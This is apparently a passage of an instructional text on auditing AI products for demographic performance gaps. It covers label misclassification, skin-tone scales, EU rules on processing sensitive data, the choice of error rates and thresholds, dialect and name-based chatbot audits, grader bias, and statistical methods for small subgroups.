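Suppose the voice-command team infers dialect from where users live. Leaving group B aside, the method correctly places 98% of the 900,000 people in group A and 90% of the 20,000 in group C. It therefore labels 18,000 members of group A as group C, along with 18,000 actual members of group C, so half the people labelled as group C belong to group A.

The team's "group C" is therefore half A and half C, and its failure rate is 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%. The team's "group A" contains only 2,000 people from group C among 884,000, so its rate rises only to 5.03%. The measured gap is 7.5 points, while the true gap is 15. If the company tolerates a gap of up to 10 points, the team will miss the defect because of the mislabelling.

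In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (a − b), where a is the share of true C speakers among the people the team puts in group C, and b is their share among those it puts in group A. Here a is 0.5 and b is about 0.002. Misclassification shrinks the measured gap most for small groups, because even a low error rate in a large group puts many of its members in the small one.

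The team can also use the formula to correct the measured gap. It can ask a few hundred randomly chosen people from each of its two groups which dialect they speak, estimate a and b from the answers, and divide the measured gap by the difference between a and b.

This correction works only if the people placed in the wrong group have the same failure rate as the rest of their true group. Speakers from group C who live among group A may have picked up some of its pronunciation, so the recogniser may make fewer errors on their speech. The C speakers whom the method identifies correctly would then have a higher failure rate than group C as a whole, and the corrected gap would be too large.

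### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Skin tone is a well-studied example of how much labelling matters. *Gender Shades* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, doctors assigned the type by asking patients how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen. Type I skin always burns and never tans, and type VI skin never burns. The dermatologist who labelled the 1,270 politicians in *Gender Shades* could not ask them about burning and tanning, and had to judge from their portraits.

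The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, to describe how skin looks. Annotators match a person to one of ten shaded orbs or colour swatches.

| | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 10 |
| Original purpose | Predicting reactions to ultraviolet light | Describing a wide range of skin tones |
| Usual method | Questions about burning and tanning | Matching to a colour reference |
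| Main weakness | Poor measure of colour, with few steps for darker skin | Neighbouring tones are hard to tell apart |

The Fitzpatrick scale originally had four skin types, and dermatologists later added types V and VI. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* reports that the scale correlates poorly with instrument measurements of skin colour. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* reports that its accuracy is especially limited for darker skin, where evaluators of face software most need it.

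Annotators agree somewhat less often on the Monk scale because it has more steps. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. One-step errors matter little if a team compares tones 1 to 3 with tones 8 to 10, but much more if it splits the scale between 5 and 6, because a one-step error there can move a person into the other group.

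Schumann and colleagues tested whether ordinary annotators could learn the Monk scale. They photographed 19 people in varied light and had 25 annotators label each image, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median label was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. But labels differed systematically by annotators' region. In a smaller trial with professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one subject a tone between 3 and 5, while those in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. A company that hires all its annotators in one country could therefore shift the labels for a whole group without noticing. For difficult images, the researchers recommend ten annotators, two from each of five regions, instead of the customary three.

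Monk was a co-author, and his labels served as the right answers, so the study shows that people can learn to use the scale as he intends, not that it works better than the Fitzpatrick scale. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, had 165 people label images with one scale or the other and found no significant difference in how well they agreed. Annotators agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin, perhaps because a face gives more context, but perhaps also because they guessed the person's race and chose a tone to match, in which case their agreement would partly reflect a shared assumption.

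The choice of skin-tone scale probably matters less than labelling carefully and reporting how it was done. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin-tone labels and found only nine that described the procedure in detail, analysed the annotators' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms to name the tones.

### What European law allows

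Data protection law restricts much of the information a team needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. These categories also cover most disabilities, but not age or sex. Inferring ethnicity from a surname doesn't avoid the prohibition, because the guess is itself data about ethnicity. Explicit consent is one exception, and Sony designed FHIBE's consent forms around it.

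The EU's AI Act provides another. Article 10(5) used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that develop or sell AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Under the new article, providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of any other AI system or model, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

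Six conditions apply in every case:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- the company sets technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
- it controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
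- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have served.

The European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored that test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

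The voice-command team might be able to rely on Article 4a. It would have to argue that failed music requests threaten a fundamental right or amount to unlawful discrimination, which is easier if group C's dialect is closely correlated with ethnicity. It would also have to explain why a paid panel of consenting speakers wouldn't be enough. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out sending the data to an outside labelling firm. The deletion rule is also hard to reconcile with a defect process, in which engineers normally rerun the test that exposed a bug for each new release. The team could keep the group error rates, but it might need new labels to find out whether the gap had returned.

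Article 4a also does not require anyone outside the high-risk category to look for bias. The AI Act's duties on data and bias in high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, but providers of these systems can rely on Article 4a now to prepare. The surrounding rules may change again. In October, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments had agreed a negotiating position on a separate law that would loosen data protection and make it easier to train AI on personal data.

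### Finding weak groups without demographic labels

A team can search for badly served users without knowing anyone's demographic group, as long as it knows which answers were wrong. One method is a decision tree, which splits the data using the yes-or-no question that best separates failures from successes, then splits each resulting group the same way. For the voice-command product, the tree might show that failures are concentrated in long commands recorded on an old device in a noisy room. Another method converts each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings that sound alike, and groups recordings with similar lists into clusters. The team then computes each cluster's failure rate and listens to recordings from the clusters with the highest rates.

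These searches can find a cause when a demographic comparison gives only a clue to it. On FHIBE, the face detector RetinaFace was less accurate for people with he/him pronouns than for those with she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues analysed its errors using the dataset's other labels and found that a lack of visible hair, often due to baldness in the he/him images, was an important factor. Engineers can do more with that finding than with the accuracy gap alone.

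Automated searches for groups with high error rates can also mislead. If a program examines 200 clusters, a few will look bad by chance, so the team has to check those clusters on new data. Barocas and colleagues point out that if everyone who wears glasses in the test photos also sits in poor light, no analysis of those photos can show whether the glasses or the lighting caused the errors.

Clustering also won't find a group whose recordings aren't similar in the features the program uses. If it sorts mainly by background noise, speakers from group C may be spread evenly across the clusters. Every cluster would then have the same 5.86% failure rate as the whole product, even though one in five of group C's commands would still fail. Even when a cluster with a high failure rate consists largely of group C, the team has to ask some of the speakers to find out which group they belong to.

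## Choosing the error rate, from face matching to chat assistants

Once the voice-command team knows which test recordings come from group C, it still has to decide what counts as a mistake. So far a mistake has meant a failed command, but products go wrong in other ways, and different mistakes hurt different people. The same test can show a wide gap between groups by one measure and none by another.

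### Four error rates and whom they hurt

| Measure | Formula | Someone it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wrong "yes" answers ÷ cases where the right answer is "no" | A man the police question because a face search returned his photo |
| False negative rate | Wrong "no" answers ÷ cases where the right answer is "yes" | A traveller whom a passport gate turns away |
| Word error rate | (Substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words spoken | A deaf viewer who relies on automatic captions |
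| Task failure rate | Tasks that did not get done ÷ tasks users attempted | A user whose kitchen lights stay on |

The false positive and false negative rates are each calculated only from cases where that error was possible, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Whom each error harms depends on the product. On a phone, a false negative locks out the owner and a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false negative may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. Patrick Grother of NIST said in 2019 that a false negative on a phone "might be merely an inconvenience", since the owner can try again, whereas a false positive in a database search adds the wrong person to a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

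The choice of error rate can determine whether anyone notices a demographic gap in face recognition. The gaps NIST found are mostly in false positives, so a vendor that publishes only its false negative rates leaves out most of the problem.

Word error rate counts every word equally, but some words matter more to users than others. If someone says "set an alarm for six fifteen" and the recogniser writes "six fifty", the word error rate is only 17%, but the alarm goes off 35 minutes late. If the recogniser turns "please turn on the lamp" into "turn on lamp", the word error rate is 40%, but the lamp still comes on. Two groups could therefore have the same word error rate but very different failure rates, for instance if the recogniser mostly drops small words for one group and mishears numbers for the other. To measure task failures, the team needs people to listen to a sample of commands and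 check whether the product did what the speaker wanted.

### One threshold for everyone

Whoever sets up a matching system has to choose its decision threshold. Suppose the voice-command product starts taking orders for goods. Before accepting an order, it compares the speaker's voice with a stored sample to verify that the account holder is speaking. For each of groups A and C, the team tests this comparison on 100,000 pairs of recordings from the same person and 100,000 pairs from different people.

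Same-person pairs score 90 on average in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5. Different-person pairs average 40 in group A and 50 in group C, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The average is higher in group C because the model learned from few speakers in that group and is worse at telling them apart. If the scores follow normal distributions, the team gets the following counts, each out of 100,000.

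| Threshold | Account holders rejected, A | Account holders rejected, C | Other people accepted, A | Other people accepted, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 3 | 135 | 2,275 |
| 75 | 135 | 135 | 23 | 621 |
| 80 | 2,275 | 2,275 | 3 | 135 |
| 85 | 15,866 | 15,866 | 0 | 23 |

At a threshold of 75, the check accepts the wrong person 27 times as often in group C as in group A, and the account holders in group C pay for the resulting orders. A team that measured only how often the product rejects its owner would miss this gap, because the false negative rates are equal across groups at every threshold. Raising everyone's threshold to 80 cuts the difference between the two groups from 598 false matches to 132 but increases the ratio to more than 40, so whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on which measure the team uses.

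The team could give group C its own threshold of 85, which would bring its false matches down to the 23 that group A has at 75. But the check would then reject nearly one in six of group C's account holders, compared with about one in 740 of group A's. This would move the gap from false matches to false rejections, and applying the rule would require knowing each speaker's dialect. AWS tells customers of its face-matching service to keep their threshold policies consistent across demographic groups. A model that distinguished between group C's voices as accurately as between group A's would remove the gap without rejecting more of group C's account holders.

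British police forces have faced the same problem. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the face search that police run on a national database of custody photos. Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the false match rate was 0.04% for white people and at least 100 times that for Asian people (4.0%) and Black people (5.5%). According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the analysts measured these rates at a lower accuracy setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had pressed to keep the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

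A stricter threshold would have this effect because it removes some right candidates along with the wrong ones. Officers immediately notice that the list is shorter, but are much less likely to notice that it leaves out innocent people. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it described as having "no statistically significant bias".

That phrase also needs a threshold. Computer Weekly reported that in the laboratory's tests of NeoFace, which police use on live video, false positives began to show a significant imbalance, with more among Black people, at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. A stricter setting is better for passers-by because it produces fewer false alarms, but it may also leave too few errors for a test to detect an imbalance, even if the ratio between groups is as large as before.

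A published error rate likewise applies only to the threshold and the kind of photo in the test. AWS suggests a threshold of about 95 for identity checks and about 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. An outside laboratory tested six groups defined by skin tone and gender at a threshold of 95, and found that none had a false negative rate above one in 3,550 or a false positive rate above one in 830,000. These results are impressive, and AWS helpfully gives the worst group's figure for both errors. But the test photos were sharp and well lit, so a customer who sets the threshold at 80 for blurry party pictures can't infer much from these rates.

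The people most affected by a threshold often have no part in choosing it. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three companies. One team built a fraud detector for companies that transfer money. Fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag almost every client. A team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. Fewer flags probably suited honest customers too, but nobody had consulted them, and the two sides had not discussed whether the remaining wrong flags would fall mainly on one group.

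### Usage as a measure of quality

A manager in Madaio and colleagues' study worked on text prediction, which suggests the next words as someone types. In the manager's view, "usage is not a success metric", though the company often judged such features by how frequently users accepted the suggestions. Product teams are tempted to compare groups by usage because they usually have plenty of data on it.

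Suppose users in groups A and C both accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. Group A's users keep 27 of them, while group C's users keep 15 and rewrite the other 15 because the wording isn't how they talk. Group A gets almost twice as many useful suggestions, but the acceptance rate is the same for both groups. Acceptance rates can also differ when quality is equal, for example if one group types faster and so ignores more good suggestions.

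The text-prediction team responded by creating measures of output quality and of how catastrophic its failures were. But several teams in the study that had created new measures found it hard to agree on whether to compare groups using those or their existing ones.

Usage data can even make a failing product look better. Suppose 30% of commands fail for half of group C's 20,000 users and 10% fail for the other half, for an average of 20%. If the worse-served half stops using the product, group C's logged failure rate will fall to 10%, even though the product hasn't improved. The product will have lost only 1% of its users, which a manager could easily attribute to seasonal variation.

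Votes are a more direct sign of satisfaction, but they show only which answer people liked, not whether it was correct or solved their problem. On the website LMArena, now called Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and choose the one they prefer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these judgments from 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so developers' needs weigh heavily in the ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner 79% of the time even though the answers often barely differed.

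### The same question in another dialect

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single right answer, so evaluators tend to keep the request the same, change something about the user and compare the answers. Outside researchers do much of this work because developers' own reports on demographic gaps are sparse (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2026).

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions in different dialects of English. They started with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, and used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite them in the grammar of African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions in lower case, without punctuation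 and with typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts, 120 for each dialect and 120 in standard English, by hand in the Amazon app.

The researchers marked an answer as incorrect if it was factually wrong or, for a question about a particular product, didn't point to the relevant text on the product's page. They also recorded when Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. Incorrect answers were significantly more common for African American, Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English.

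Much of the trouble arose when questions omitted the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases, or 6%. When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus ignored the question and searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%. This is close to an ideal bug report because an engineer can reproduce the failure in seconds and tell when it is fixed.

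The study's weak point is that software generated its dialect prompts. Multi-VALUE changes grammar and some pronunciation features that show up in spelling, but not vocabulary, and it left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the originals. Harvey and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence of bias against text in these dialects, not against their speakers, who may write to a shopping assistant quite differently. They think the best alternative is to collect prompts from speakers themselves, which costs more.

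*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026) uses recorded conversations instead of artificial dialect. The recordings come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which also supplied the Black speakers in Koenecke's speech study. In one of the tests, a model continues a conversation, and the researchers check whether it adapts to the speaker's dialect or defaults to mainstream English. The input is authentic, but failures are harder to identify, because some users might like an assistant that talks as they do, while others might feel mocked.

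Evaluators can make the same comparison across languages if someone checks whether translation has made a question harder. Researchers often use multiple-choice questions because they avoid arguments about what a good answer is. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to test models on six dialects of English and to look for individual grammatical rules that cause errors. Multiple-choice tests are less realistic, though, because few people ask an assistant to choose between A, B, C and D.

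A team should also run these tests on the product that people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from the programming interface, through which developers send requests to a model, may not hold for the consumer chatbot built on the same model, partly because a chatbot may personalise its answers. An imitation of the product can still be useful for some purposes. When Harvey and colleagues built an imitation of Rufus from another company's model, it matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they couldn't use it to measure incorrect answers.

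### The same question from a different user

Another design keeps the prompt the same and changes the information the assistant has about the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, did this on a large scale. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers to each under different names, which people typically associate with women or men, or with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The tests covered six models and 1.1 million prompts from 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code.

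GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers. It found no statistically significant difference in quality, including accuracy and clarity, by gender or race. It also looked for stereotypes, which required more care because an assistant can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. The researchers' example was a request for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the assistant picks either meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of the female-male pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes:

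net stereotype rate = stereotyped pairs ÷ all pairs − reversed pairs ÷ all pairs

In the example, this gives 25% − 25% = 0. On a random sample of real prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and below 1% for the others.

This is good evidence that a name alone seldom changed ChatGPT's answers much, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT served all groups equally well, because the study compared answers to identical prompts. As the researchers acknowledge, it could not show whether Black users received worse answers because of how they wrote. The same test would not have detected Rufus's trouble with the missing "is".

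OpenAI still used a version of the test in 2026. According to its safety report for GPT-5.6, the company ran more than 600 prompts with male and female names, and GPT-4o again graded the responses. OpenAI chose the prompts because they had produced high rates of bias in an older model. It divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The test covers gender stereotypes but doesn't measure whether one group gets less accurate answers.

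Evaluators can also give the assistant a fuller description of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. According to Eloundou and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Because the questions had known answers, lower accuracy clearly means worse service.

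Open-ended advice is harder to judge. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), researchers sent questions about quitting smoking to six models from four providers, on behalf of users of different ages and levels of expertise. Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of that difference is good medical practice, so requiring equal rates would make the advice worse. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to experts than to novices. Experts may want shorter answers, but counting facts can't show whether a model left out one they needed.

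The choice of measure can also hide a gap entirely. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports on requests for career advice from users with eight different stated identities. The models never refused, so a team that counted only refusals would have found no gap. Answer length was also similar across identities, at about 145 to 155 words. The answers differed in tone, measured by sentiment, politeness and hedging. With only 30 prompts per identity, some of these differences may be due to chance, and it isn't clear that users would mind them.

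### When the grader treats groups differently

People can grade only a small fraction of an assistant's answers, so evaluators increasingly use another model. That grader makes mistakes of its own. It can mark a good answer as a failure, which is a false positive, or pass a bad one, which is a false negative. If r is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures, then

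measured failure rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose an assistant fails 10% of the time for both group A and group C, and the grader catches 90% of the failures in each. It wrongly marks down 2% of good answers for group A but 8% for group C, perhaps because the user's dialect affects its grading. The measured failure rates are then 10.8% for group A and 16.2% for group C, a 5.4-point gap, even though the true rates are equal. Grader errors can also hide a real gap. If the assistant fails 20% of the time for group C, but the grader catches only half of those failures and wrongly marks down 1% of the good answers, the measured rate for group C is 10.8%, the same as for group A.

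Research on reward models, which score answers while developers train an assistant, gives reason to expect such differences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English, and that they often gave the African American English texts lower scores. A biased reward model can do more damage than a biased test because the assistant learns from its scores.

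In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. One tweet in each pair was in African American English and the other expressed the same intent in standard English. The models tended to rate the African American English version less favourably. The bias was worse when the models rated both versions together, and it was also worse when the prompt named the dialects. Further training reduced the bias on some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

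Part of this effect may not be due to dialect. Harvey and colleagues had criticised the same collection of tweets a year earlier because the online workers who wrote the standard English versions had often made them more formal and removed swear words, despite instructions to keep most of them. A model that scores polite, well-punctuated text higher would show a gap even if it had no bias against African American English, and showing it both versions at once would make the contrast in politeness more obvious. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but a team whose grader reads users' own words should assume that it could affect the scores.

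Eloundou and colleagues had a different problem with their grader, GPT-4o. When the prompt showed which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the groups were swapped. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. They then compared the grader's ratings with human ratings on a small sample of answers to public prompts. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. One of Meta's Llama models reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison and did about as well as GPT-4o on the others. OpenAI's results on racial stereotypes, especially those for Hispanic users, therefore deserve less confidence than its results on gender.

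The voice-command team would face this problem if it added a chat assistant and had a model grade the answers. It should hide group labels from the grader and, where possible, replace a general question about quality with a narrow one, such as whether the answer gives the opening time the user asked for. It also needs people who speak each dialect to grade a sample from each group by hand, so that it can estimate s and f separately for groups A and C and correct the measured rates. Measuring only the overall agreement between the grader and people would hide a bad result for group C, just as the overall failure rate did.

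### Starting from the complaint

A team can choose a measure by first writing down what a badly served user would complain about. For the voice-command product, the complaint is "it didn't do what I asked", so the main measure should be the task failure rate. When the product takes orders, a user could also complain that "it let my flatmate buy things on my account". The team then also needs the voice check's false positive rate, along with its false negative rate, which covers owners it fails to recognise. A Rufus user might complain that "it showed me other jackets when I asked about this one", and the researchers could count how often that happened.

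The person who complains about an error may not be the customer. The vendor of a police face search has to measure both false matches and missed matches, because an error rate that satisfies the police may not show how often people in the database are wrongly matched.

When the right measure is too slow or expensive to compute for every release, the voice-command team could use word error rate from day to day, as long as it regularly checks that word error rate and task failures rise and fall together within each group. Word error rate may track task failures for group A but not for group C, whose errors may fall on different words.

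The rule misses some failures because people can't complain about a failure they never see. A smoker won't know that the assistant left out a treatment, and a user called Ashley won't know what it would have told Brian. For products that give advice, the team therefore has to compare the answers different people get and ask what users would object to if they could see them.

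## When a measured gap is real

The voice-command team now counts failed commands. In its test, 20% of group C's commands fail, compared with 5% of group A's. Chance can produce such a difference if the test contains few commands from group C. Even if the difference is real, group C may use the product in harder conditions, such as noisy rooms, and engineers may blame the group's dialect for failures that the noise caused.

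### How many commands a group needs

Suppose the team draws 2,000 commands at random and has people check whether each one worked. Group C's speakers give 2% of commands, so only about 40 of the 2,000 are theirs. If 8 of those fail, the measured failure rate is 20%, but another 40 commands could easily have produced 5 failures or 12.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a team calculates 95% intervals correctly, about 95 in every 100 will contain the true rate. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of commands. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations and found that its intervals were too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples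 the data thousands of times, had the same problem.

The textbook formula breaks down completely when nothing fails. If a group's 10 test commands all work, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although a product that fails 20% of the time would get through 10 commands without a failure about once in nine tries. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

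The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is the failure rate the team would get after adding about two failures and two successes to the sample. The interval runs from 0% to 27.8% for no failures in 10 commands, and from 10.5% to 34.8% for 8 failures in 40.

Group A had 90 failures in 1,800 commands, which gives an interval of 4.1% to 6.1%, so the product very probably works less well for group C. But the team can't tell whether group C's commands fail one time in ten or one time in three. If the company's limit is a 10% failure rate for every group, the verdict depends on a single command, because with 7 failures instead of 8, group C's interval would start at 8.7% and include the limit.

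Verdicts close to a limit can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval contained the limit, and in none of the other 43.

To measure a 20% failure rate to within 3 points either way, the team needs 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03², or about 683 commands from group C. A random sample of all commands would have to include about 34,000 to contain that many. If the team instead oversamples group C by drawing 683 commands from each of its three groups, it has to check only 2,049, hardly more than before. It must then weight the three rates by the groups' real shares when it calculates the overall rate, because their simple average is 12.3%, not 5.86%. The overall rate's margin of error also grows from 1.0 points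 to about 1.5, but the company can probably accept that.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows how little a proportional sample can reveal about a small group. In its example, the permitted failure rate is 5%, and a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. The system has an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 random cases and passes an audit of 1,600 almost every time. A proportional audit would need 31,200 cases to check the small group reliably, and only 312 of them would come from that group.

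Some groups are so small that no result could count as statistical evidence of a gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the results must be to count as evidence for each group size. Suppose a lender's model refuses half of all applicants, including all four from one small community. Chance alone would produce four refusals 6.25% of the time, so even the worst possible result does not meet the usual 5% cut-off. The team would have to find more cases or investigate the four individually.

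### Many clips from few speakers

The 683 commands must also come from enough people. The formulas above treat each command as independent evidence, but commands from the same speaker share a voice, a microphone and often a room. Suppose 34 speakers from group C record about 20 commands each, and the results of any two commands from one speaker have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size then shrinks by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. The 683 commands give the same precision as about 235 commands from 235 people, and the margin grows from 3 points to about 5.

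Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, measured how often this problem causes false alarms. They simulated two groups of speakers, each with 5,000 clips and the same average error rate, then tested for a gap using an ordinary bootstrap interval. A sound method would wrongly find a gap about 5% of the time. The bootstrap wrongly found one 8.0% of the time with 500 speakers per group who differed little from one another, and 42.6% of the time with 100 speakers per group who differed more.

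Their remedy is a regression that gives every speaker an effect of their own:

log(expected word errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect.

The model treats the speakers as a random sample from their group and estimates how much they vary. A few poorly recognised speakers then no longer make their whole group look badly served, and the false alarm rate returned to about 5%.

The same researchers compared men and women in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of recorded speech. In one of its test sets, with 40 speakers, the recogniser's error rate was 14% lower for men than for women. In another, with 33 speakers, it was 34% higher for men. These results contradict each other, yet both were statistically significant in the ordinary analysis, and neither was significant after the researchers allowed for speaker effects.

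Koenecke's finding that speech recognisers make more errors with Black speakers needs the same check, because its 4,282 matched clips came from only 105 people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) averaged each speaker's clips before comparing groups. The racial gap remained significant, but there was no longer any evidence that race and gender combine to produce more errors than the sum of their separate effects. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) applied the speaker-effects regression to another collection of recordings and found significant differences between Black or African American speakers and every other ethnic group.

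### Many groups at once

The more groups a team tests, the more gaps it should expect to find by chance. A test at the 5% level flags about one in 20 groups that have no problem. If the team computes the 215 rates that its four traits allow, it should expect about 11 false flags even if the product works equally well for everyone.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction for testing many groups at once. For each group, the team calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if none existed, and ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest. With 26 groups, it compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 5% ÷ 26, the next with 2 × 5% ÷ 26, and so on. It finds the last group whose p-value is below its limit, then flags that group and all those ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flags will be false.

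Correcting for the number of groups works only if the p-values are accurate, which is hard to ensure for small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 per group, and combined the correction with four tests. Two of the tests still produced far too many false flags, so teams that use the correction still need to collect enough data on each group.

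Teams often report only the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, a figure that chance is especially likely to inflate. Suppose a product fails on 10% of commands for each of 20 groups, and the team tests 100 commands from each. The measured rates will typically miss the true rate by about 3 points, but the highest and lowest of the 20 will be about 11 points apart on average. A company that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points would then open a defect for a product that works equally well for every group.

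In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) checked six ways of summarising gaps in one number, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. In simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, every summary exaggerated the true disparity, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A team that measured gaps across 40 languages and across 15 age bands could therefore conclude that its product had a language problem merely because there were more languages than age bands.

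The variance is the easiest summary to correct because noise adds a known amount to it:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error of the rates.

In the example with 20 groups, the measured rates have a variance of about 9 squared points and the average squared standard error is also about 9, so the corrected variance is about zero. A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance needs a further correction because the bootstrap adds its own noise. Lum and colleagues used both corrections on a standard US census dataset to compare a model's true positive rates across races and across age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences for both traits, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove the model treated the groups equally, because some groups were very small.

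The variance also doesn't show which group is badly served, which an engineer needs to know. A simpler safeguard is to find the worst group in one half of the data and measure its rate in the other. The luck that put the group at the bottom in the first half won't carry over to the second.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

When a team can't collect more data on a small group, it can use data from related groups, which statisticians call borrowing strength. For example, a team with only 10 commands from women over 75 in group C can combine them with commands from other members of group C, other women and other people over 75 to make an estimate for that small group.

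Herlihy and colleagues do it with structured regression, which has five steps.

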